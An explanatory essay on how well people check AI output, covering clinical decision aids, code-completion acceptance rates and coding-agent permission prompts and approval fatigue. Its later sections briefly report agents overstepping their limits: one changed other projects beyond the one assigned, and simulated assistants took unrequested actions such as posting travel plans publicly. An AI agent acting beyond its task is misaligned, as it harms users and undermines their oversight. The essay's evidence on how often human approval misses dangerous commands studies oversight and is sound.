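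| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time, though the mammogram was on the screen and they did not have to look anything up. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with reading the images unaided. A 30% error rate is also high for a product that a hospital would buy.

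Other studies also found that seniority helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, those at the higher of two training levels had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, although the sample was small. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, as expected if the effort of checking discourages them from doing it.

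### Wrong answers with convincing citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors the AI made on its own. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

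This procedure is close to Shaw's advice to answer first and consult the AI afterwards. It also made everyone look at the evidence. The results below for the 736 decisions come from the published counts.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 31 of 48 cases. The citations seem to have mattered a lot. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

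These doctors compared the output with a source, and the comparison misled them. Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can cover the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, though, and the good and bad citations were not randomly assigned, so physicians who were unsure of the answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch.

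Resisting advice also lowered the physicians' scores. They would have scored 87.5%, about five points higher, if they had copied all of CORA's answers. They avoided 31 of CORA's errors by sticking to their own view, but they also kept 61 wrong answers when CORA was right. Everett and colleagues found something similar in a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with it did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

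Physicians' accuracy rose by 16.1 points on decisions where CORA was right and fell by 18.5 points where it was wrong. If they had responded the same way at other error rates, CORA's advice would have improved their average accuracy until it was wrong about 47% of the time, a much higher error rate than in the study. A tool can therefore make doctors more accurate on average even if they miss many of its mistakes.

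### A draft reply about a stool test

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages before a clinician asks for one. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* follows 100 Dutch clinicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks, and prints one draft beside the message the clinician sent.

The patient had recently had norovirus and was going to send in a stool sample. According to the draft, the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and the patient should wait until then for the most accurate result. The clinician wrote that the sample was for a calprotectin test and advised waiting four weeks.

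Calprotectin is a protein that indicates gut inflammation, and a recent infection can raise it. The draft's advice would have made sense for a test that looks for the virus. To catch the problem, the clinician had to check the test order in the patient's record to see what the laboratory would measure, and know enough medicine to realise that the infection could affect it. Looking up how long norovirus stays in the stool would not have helped, since the clinician's own reply gives the same three weeks. A patient who followed the draft might have sent the sample a week too early and got a misleading result. The researchers did not plant this flaw, and they present the exchange only as an example.

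The clinicians started from the draft for 58% of their replies and from a blank page for the rest. They kept more than a tenth of the suggested text in 227 of the 919 replies, so they sent the draft unedited in at most a quarter of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real pilots made little use of drafts and that nearly all drafts needed edits.

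A clinician who edits an AI draft may only be changing the tone, so an edit doesn't always mean they caught an error. But some edits do correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, a study of AI-written notes, found that clinicians often revise details such as names and medication doses.

Clinicians also seem to choose the better drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't. That is still more than one error for every four drafts used, and it counts errors in the drafts, not in the messages that patients received. The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle errors of clinical reasoning, such as the one in the stool-test draft.

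### Does it matter who asked?

A doctor who asks for advice has a question in mind, which could make the answer easier to check because the doctor knows what it should cover. But doctors are also likely to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to spot a mistake. An unrequested draft can arrive before the doctor has thought about the case, or the doctor may already know the answer and have no particular reason to use the draft.

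Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant that gave advice without being asked. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors' top three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

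When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. The assistant also ran in the background of the other consultations, where the doctors could not see its suggestions, and they made the same mistake in 38.8% of those cases. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and this difference was not statistically significant. Most studies of over-reliance have no such baseline. The cases were deliberately hard, the comparison group had no reference works, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

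Comparing this study with the trial in Pakistan, where advice was optional, does not settle the question. The two studies differ in their cases, error rates and measures, and the radiology study, where suggestions also appeared automatically, had larger losses than either. Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments are no more conclusive.

A direct test would randomly assign doctors to see the same flawed advice either automatically or only after pressing a button. It would have to count mistakes among all doctors, including those who never pressed the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 doctors press the button and 40% of those 70 follow the wrong advice, while 28 of the 100 doctors who see it automatically follow it. Both groups make 28 mistakes, although the doctors who asked for the advice were worse at checking it.

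### Unrequested alerts in Kenyan clinics

The largest of these studies, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, involved real patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who often see patients without a doctor. The tool automatically checks what the officer enters in the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer then has to decide whether the AI is right.

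An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which signal a critical concern. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

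Even if every neutral or unsafe alert led to an unjustified decision, 634 of those 716 decisions would still have concerned advice that the panel considered safe. The main problem in these clinics was probably that officers ignored good advice or followed only part of it. Planted-error studies measure the opposite problem, following bad advice, and would have missed this one because they make bad advice so common. The review of red alerts misses cases where the tool wrongly shows green, which give the officer no advice to reject and may be reassuring.

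Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71) and an appropriate diagnosis (1.74). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients seen without the tool, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. According to them, an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network.

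These results are better evidence than the planted-error trials about whether such a tool is worth having, because its errors occurred at their natural rate. But they are weaker evidence about checking, because an officer who followed every alert without thinking would also have done well.

### Responsibility for the decision

None of these experiments varied the doctors' liability, and doctors in the simulations had none. In the Kenyan trial, the officers remained fully responsible for their patients. That may be why they often departed from the advice, but the panel thought most of their decisions about it were wrong.

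In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that responsibility for a decision stays with the doctor. One said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Three others said an output had come close to strongly swaying them. These are self-reports, and most of the trainees had encountered hallucinations, which may have made them careful for reasons unrelated to liability.

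*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that physicians wrote during real care with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is good evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the result would have been the same whether they checked the chatbot carefully or ignored it.

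Liability gives doctors more to lose from an error, so it should encourage checks they would otherwise skip to save time. It can do less when a doctor checks but misses the error, as when a radiologist looks at the image and sees what the AI suggested, or a dermatologist reads a citation and wrongly finds it convincing. It could even make some doctors more likely to follow the AI, since overriding a red alert leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use.

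## Code completion: what an acceptance rate measures

Most code completions arrive without being asked for, as the alerts did for the officers in the Kenyan clinics. When a programmer pauses, a tool such as GitHub Copilot sends part of the code written so far to a language model and shows the continuation as grey text at the cursor. The programmer accepts it by pressing tab and rejects it by pressing escape or typing something different. The programmer counts as the requester because their typing triggers the suggestion, but they may only have stopped to think.

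A programmer can also request code by writing a comment that describes it and waiting. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) compares completion with two other kinds of coding tool, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Completion tools log what happens to each suggestion, so researchers have acceptance figures for very large numbers of people. These figures are often a company's main evidence that a tool is useful, but they contain little information about whether programmers check the suggestions.

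### Acceptance and persistence

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study by GitHub staff, measured the acceptance rate and the persistence rate. The persistence rate is the share of accepted suggestions that remain in the code unchanged after a set time. A looser version also counts suggestions in which less than about a third of the text was edited.

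Researchers matched survey answers from 2,047 users of Copilot's free preview with four weeks of telemetry from early 2022. The average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, or 27%. Averaged over users, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds; after ten minutes, 46% were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged.

Users accepted an average of just over 31 suggestions a day. The web version of *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, a later article on the same data, gives the figure as 312, apparently because a footnote mark has run into the number. At 312 a day, the average user would have reached the four-week total in less than two days.

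Among all US users, the acceptance rate was 21.2% in working hours, 23% at other times on weekdays and 23.5% at weekends. These differences are weak evidence that people check less when they are relaxed, because the time itself made little difference once Ziegler and colleagues took each user's habits into account. People accepted a smaller share of suggestions outside their own usual hours, so someone who normally worked on weekdays accepted a smaller share at the weekend. The weekend average is probably higher because different people are coding, perhaps on projects that suit the tool better.

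GitHub compared several figures from its logs with how productive people reported feeling. The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, but at 0.24 it accounted for only about 6% of the variation. The share of accepted suggestions that were unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with reported productivity.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer with a faulty tab key could accept 80% of suggestions by accident, and that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by splitting suggestions in half. A programmer who accepts 30 of 100 whole suggestions would see 130 pieces and accept 60 if the tool split each suggestion and showed the second half only after the programmer accepted the first. The rate would rise from 30% to 46%, but the programmer would end up with the same code.

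Persistence is no better as a measure of checking. An accepted suggestion may stay unchanged because somebody tested it carefully and found it correct, or because it is wrong but nobody examined it. A programmer may also edit a correct suggestion just to rename a variable.

### Programmers label their own sessions

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied what programmers do between logged keystrokes. Each of 21 programmers from a large organisation did a short task, such as training a machine-learning model or adding a feature to existing code, with Copilot switched on. Eleven had never used Copilot before. Immediately after the task, all 21 watched a recording of their screen and labelled each stretch with one of 12 activities. Together they saw 1,024 suggestions and accepted 34%, with individual rates from 14% to 61%.

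Thinking about or verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity. Writing new code took about 14%. Much of the time spent on suggestions may have been plain reading. Running the code and looking up documentation had separate labels, so the 22.4% leaves out some of the most reliable checks.

One participant wanted the position of the largest value in a table of correlations. Copilot suggested code that returned the value itself. The participant rejected it, rewrote the comment to ask for "the two features most correlated", and accepted the next suggestion, which found every position of the table's largest value. But every feature correlates perfectly with itself, so unless earlier code had removed these self-correlations, the accepted line would have returned their positions instead of a pair of different features. A programmer can reject one wrong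 suggestion and still accept another whose fault only becomes obvious when the code runs.

### Accepting now and checking later

Participants used a separate label for deferred checking 61 times. They had some good reasons to defer. Copilot displayed suggestions in plain grey, but accepted code appeared in the colours that help programmers read it. Copilot also sometimes suggested a program one line at a time. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a suggested line uses a function called "cost" that Copilot has not yet written. A programmer can't fully check that line until the function exists, so it makes sense to accept a few lines and check them together.

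Participants accepted 98% of the suggestions they were deferring, but this is almost no evidence about their behaviour, because acceptance was part of the label's definition. They examined 53.2% of the deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them, which is more informative. They may have examined some of the others later, perhaps together with the lines that followed, and some not at all.

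Participants edited an accepted suggestion with probability 0.53 if they had deferred checking it and 0.18 if they had checked it first. The deferred suggestions were not significantly longer than the rest, so length doesn't explain the gap. Late checks may have exposed errors that an earlier check would have kept out of the file. Participants may also have deferred suggestions they already expected to change. Either way, they returned to much of the code they had accepted without checking first.

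However, they each worked on only one small task, for about 12 minutes on average. A programmer who defers checks all morning across several files has many more chances to forget one.

Deferral also distorts estimates of how long people spend checking, because a log that ends when the user accepts a suggestion leaves out any checking done afterwards. For deferred suggestions, Mozannar and colleagues found an average verification time of 3.25 seconds when they counted only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds when they included the time afterwards. Even when participants had checked a suggestion before accepting it, they checked it again afterwards 19% of the time.

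### What happened to the other 70%

Many of the rejections in Mozannar and colleagues' study seem to have happened without programmers pausing to review the suggestion, so a 30% acceptance rate isn't evidence that they carefully examined every suggestion and turned down 70% of them. Some rejections surely do involve a pause, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, where they write that a rejection can force developers to stop their work to review and discard irrelevant code.

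In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants saw 234 Copilot suggestions while they were writing a comment or other instruction for it. They accepted 10.7% of these and rejected about 209, nearly a third of all rejections in the study. The researchers report that participants consistently ignored suggestions at such moments.

The published rates allow a rough estimate for the rest. Participants accepted about 80% of the suggestions they were checking, 98% of those they deferred, and about 10% of those that appeared while they were busy with something else. They deferred about 6 in every 100 suggestions. If x is the number in every 100 that they were checking, then

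0.8x + 0.98 × 6 + 0.1 × (94 − x) ≈ 34,

which gives x ≈ 27.

| What the programmer was doing | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the suggestion | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Deferring the check | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Something else, mostly typing or planning | 67 | 7 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 66 |

On this estimate, only about 6 of the 66 rejections clearly followed a check, and 13 of the 34 acceptances did not. These figures are approximate, partly because the paper gives the acceptance rate during checking as 80% in a table and 70% in the text. Using 70% would raise x, the number of suggestions checked per 100, to about 31. Participants also had to label a stretch as typing if they typed at any point in it, even if they had looked at the suggestion first, so some of the other 60 rejections probably involved a quick look.

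The speed of a rejection can also suggest whether the programmer read the suggestion. Based on pilot studies, *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal. That is hardly enough time to read a line of code. Rejecting a suggestion unread shouldn't count as a review, though it does no harm if the programmer goes on to write good code.

Two programmers with the same 30% acceptance rate can therefore check suggestions very differently. One might read every suggestion, test the promising ones and keep 30 in 100. The other might ignore 70 and accept the remaining 30 because they look about right.

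### Why acceptance rises with use

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) analysed telemetry from 934,533 Copilot users and found that people accept more suggestions the longer they use the tool. ITPro's news report on the analysis, *GitHub*, gives acceptance rates of 28.9% for the first three months of use, 32.1% for the next three and close to 34% for the sixth month.

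Dohmke and colleagues attribute the rise partly to growing trust. If they are right, people might be checking less, but the telemetry doesn't measure trust or checking. People may also get better at using the tool. They learn which comments and function names produce useful code, as the participant with the table of correlations was doing, and can then accept more suggestions while checking just as carefully.

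People in their sixth month were also using a later version of Copilot than they had in their first. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* attributes the increase in Copilot's acceptance figures since early 2022 to improvements to the model and to the prompts it receives.

The average acceptance rate could also rise without anyone changing their behaviour, if people who disliked the suggestions gave up and left a more enthusiastic group behind. DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity*, a newsletter summary of three experiments in companies, offers some evidence for this. It reports that developers with longer tenure were 4.3% less likely to accept suggestions, and that those with shorter tenure were more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month.

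But differences in experience are too small to explain the whole rise. Dohmke and colleagues divided users into five groups by their earlier activity on GitHub. The least experienced group accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most experienced 26.2%. Even if everyone outside the least experienced group had left, the average would have reached only about 32%, not 34%. Users also differ in other ways, so differences in who left could still have contributed to the rise.

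Dohmke and colleagues also report that acceptances rise with days of use when they control for the number of suggestions and compare each user with their own earlier record. This is good evidence that the rise isn't mainly caused by users leaving. But it can't separate the effect of learning from that of better models, because users gain experience over the same period in which the models may improve. Comparing new and long-standing users on the same day would hold the model constant, but the long-standing users would again be those who had chosen to stay.

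Smaller studies don't settle the question. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), participants used Amazon's completion tool on three tasks and kept 39% of the code lines it suggested in the first, 58% in the second and 66% in the third. The paper suggests that they were becoming more confident, but the tasks differed, so the later ones may have suited the tool better. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, people who had used Copilot before accepted 37.6% of suggestions and newcomers accepted 29.3%, but the study had only 21 participants, and they varied too much to establish a difference between the groups.

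Jiang and colleagues studied about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers at a large technology company. They found that developers accepted a smaller share of suggestions in newer versions of the programming software, which generally came with newer versions of the model. The company's explanation was that the model had learned from older code, so its suggestions fitted less well as programming libraries changed.

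Copilot's acceptance rate most plausibly rose because the models improved and people became more skilled at using them, with a small contribution from users leaving. Users may also have started checking less, but the acceptance rate would be much the same either way.

### Experience works in both directions

Experienced programmers accept fewer code completions than less experienced programmers do, but they accept more of the changes proposed by agents, which edit whole files in response to an instruction. If acceptance were a sign of carelessness, we would expect experienced programmers to accept less in both cases.

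Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the use of Cursor, an AI programming tool that offers both completion and an agent. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that the study covered 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) had a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. This difference is relative, so if the average developer accepted 50% of the agent's edits, the more experienced one would accept 53%.

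In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published by Cursor, Schulz offers three possible reasons why experienced developers accept more of the agent's code. They may give agents better instructions, choose tasks with clearer limits, or be more confident that they can judge the result. Sarkar's data give some support to the first reason, since experienced developers more often asked the agent for a plan before any code, and people who planned first also accepted more.

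People who are more confident in judging code could check it better or check it less. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, though most designers are presumably less able to judge it. The designers may have asked for simpler things. But if experts and relative outsiders can both have high acceptance rates, the rate is a poor guide to how carefully either group checks the code.

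The study also found no significant change in how often companies reversed code changes after the agent became Cursor's default. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but later review and testing may have caught errors that the developers who accepted the code missed.

### Recent acceptance rates

Newer acceptance rates are close to those from 2022 and 2023. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives a rate of about 30% for the cloud-based tool from JetBrains, which makes programming software. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Dasdan, Bakal and colleagues (2025) report that developers at ZoomInfo, a business data company, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions over 26 days in late 2024. The rate was usually higher at weekends, as at GitHub, and Dasdan and colleagues don't know why.

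ZoomInfo's developers accepted 20% of the suggested lines. Based on the daily averages, a suggestion had about 2.3 lines and an acceptance added about 1.4, so developers favoured short suggestions or took only part of longer ones. Short suggestions are easier to check, so favouring them is compatible with sensible selection. But the company counts a partial acceptance as a full one, so the 33% acceptance rate overstates how often developers accepted a whole suggestion.

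These rates could be similar even if people's habits had changed, because the tools decide which suggestions to display. JetBrains's researchers estimate that their tool could in theory avoid generating about two-thirds of its suggestions without affecting users. If a programmer would accept 30 of 100 suggestions and a filter hid 40 of the other 70, the acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 50%, even though the programmer would accept the same code with the same amount of checking.

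Jiang and colleagues built a filter of this kind, which predicts before a suggestion appears whether the developer will accept it. It was right 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Its 12 inputs describe the recent history of the developer and the project, along with the software version, but not the code in the suggestion.

We would expect this if developers often accept or reject suggestions out of habit. It doesn't prove that they do, because some projects probably get consistently better suggestions, and a careful developer would accept more of those. But it suggests that a developer's acceptances are weak evidence that they judged each suggestion on its merits.

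### When the accepted code is insecure

None of these logs records whether the accepted code was right. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring that. The researchers gave 47 people programming tasks in which a mistake could create a security flaw. Some could use an assistant built on an OpenAI code model, and the others worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

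Security flaws are hard to notice because insecure code often works in ordinary use. A programmer who runs an accepted suggestion and gets the expected result has checked for functional errors, but not for security flaws. One of Mozannar and colleagues' participants similarly worried that bugs could "sneak-in and go unnoticed".

Perry and colleagues' participants wrote their own requests to the assistant, so the experiment did not test suggestions that appear automatically. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into rephrasing their requests produced code with fewer vulnerabilities. But these participants chose how to work, so they may already have known more about security.

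## Coding agents: approving one action after another

With code completion, the programmer decides which suggestions to keep. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a programming task, and its user must also decide what it may do along the way. Some actions, such as deleting data or sending a file to another computer, have effects that don't appear in the finished code. Many agents therefore show permission prompts, where the user approves or rejects a single action before it runs.

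### From one request to dozens of prompts

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make the login page reject expired passwords. The agent reads the relevant files, edits two of them and runs the tests. A test fails because a package is missing, so the agent installs the package, edits a third file and runs the tests again. The programmer may not have thought of any of these actions beforehand.

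In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read the project's files freely. It needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The password job would produce six approval prompts, and a change to twenty files could easily produce dozens.

In March 2026, Claude Code's default was still manual mode, in which users approve one action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* conceded that month that users could not start a large task and walk away. A separate Anthropic study found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so they face many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*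 (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%, so the share of prompts that users rejected had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed better actions. The people answering prompts may have changed too, because Anthropic introduced an alternative to answering them in March.

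Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the rate alone is poor evidence of that. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves the other 99.9%. The table compares four imaginary reviewers who each see 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Safe actions rejected | Dangerous action | Approval rate |
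|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only what is dangerous | 0 | Rejected | 99.9% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | Approved | 100% |
| Rejects unhelpful actions, misses the danger | 30 | Approved | 97% |
| Rejects unhelpful actions, catches the danger | 29 | Rejected | 97% |

The last two have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, although only one of them catches the dangerous action. If dangerous actions are this rare, nearly all rejections must be for other reasons, such as a command that would waste time.

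The approval rate also leaves out people who no longer receive prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These figures are better evidence of missing review than the approval rate, because nobody checks an action beforehand if it runs without a prompt. But some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment where a mistake could do little damage.

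People report mixed habits. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote.

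### Plans and single steps

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that people scrutinise plans more.

However, a plan covers many actions, so it gives the user more to object to. If users object to 3% of actions and a plan contains 16 of them, the chance that they object to at least one is

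1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

The whole gap could therefore arise even if people examined plans and single actions with equal care. Real objections aren't independent in this way, and people may reject a plan just to refine it, so neither 39% nor 97% measures how much people check.

There are still good reasons to expect people to review plans better than single actions. A plan describes the work in terms of the programmer's own goal, and it arrives before the programmer has answered many other prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plans and previews of file changes among the most informative things an approver can see. Most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies 31 reports, out of 290 about agents and files, in which the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command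 but not its effect on the files. In about 80 others, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

Wu and colleagues' survey also suggests that having something concrete to look at helps developers check actions. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. They may have been more careful to begin with, though general carefulness about code did not have the same association.

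Reviewing a plan can't entirely replace reviewing each step. A programmer who approves "tidy up the old test data" hasn't seen which folder the agent will delete. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Reviewing a plan would have caught that mistake only if the plan had listed the files to be changed.

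### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to test whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

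The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then they were rejecting dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code's users reject ordinary ones.

The decline fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. If fast clickers reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers, the decline would partly reflect which testers remained late in a session.

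Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval in a product it sells. The study's design probably made people look less careful than they are at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a deleted file. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is good evidence that a permission prompt can fail badly, but a poor estimate of how often programmers would approve the same command on a live system.

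An experiment independent of AI companies produced a much higher figure. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time and approved the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

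Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, and the session ended after 18 prompts. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. However, many of the unwanted actions were matters of taste. Of the participants, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, while 21% approved the public post. Together, the two experiments suggest that prompt design matters a great deal, but they differ in too many ways to show how much.

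In Yan's experiment, people did not review actions any better when they saw fewer prompts. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions automatically and left people to decide on the other ten. These people blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which makes the comparison less reliable. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so cutting hundreds of prompts to a handful could still help.

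Even a reliable reader has limited reason to study every prompt. Yan's first group spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Suppose that 8 seconds of reading catches 60% of dangerous actions and that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. By the formula for when checking pays, reading a prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous action would cost the user more than

8 / (0.001 × 0.6) ≈ 13,300 seconds,

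or 3.7 hours. The loss of a customer database would cost far more, and the loss of a scratch file far less. A sensible user would therefore skim most prompts and slow down for the risky ones. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The trouble is that the user has to recognise a risky prompt while skimming, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous one.

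### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

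People may review less as they come to trust the agent. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users switch from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight requires being "in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require approving every action.

The increase in interruptions is evidence for Anthropic's reading, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. But users without approval prompts can't reject an action and can only step in by interrupting, so some of the new interruptions may just replace rejections. If a turn has ten prompts and users reject 3% of them, they reject at least one action in about 26% of turns. If another 20% of sessions then run without prompts, about 5% of all turns lose such a rejection, slightly more than the four-point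 rise in interruptions. With two prompts per turn, only about 1% do. Anthropic doesn't report the number of prompts per turn, so experienced users could be stepping in more or less often overall.

Users also interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic also acknowledges experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Among its own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

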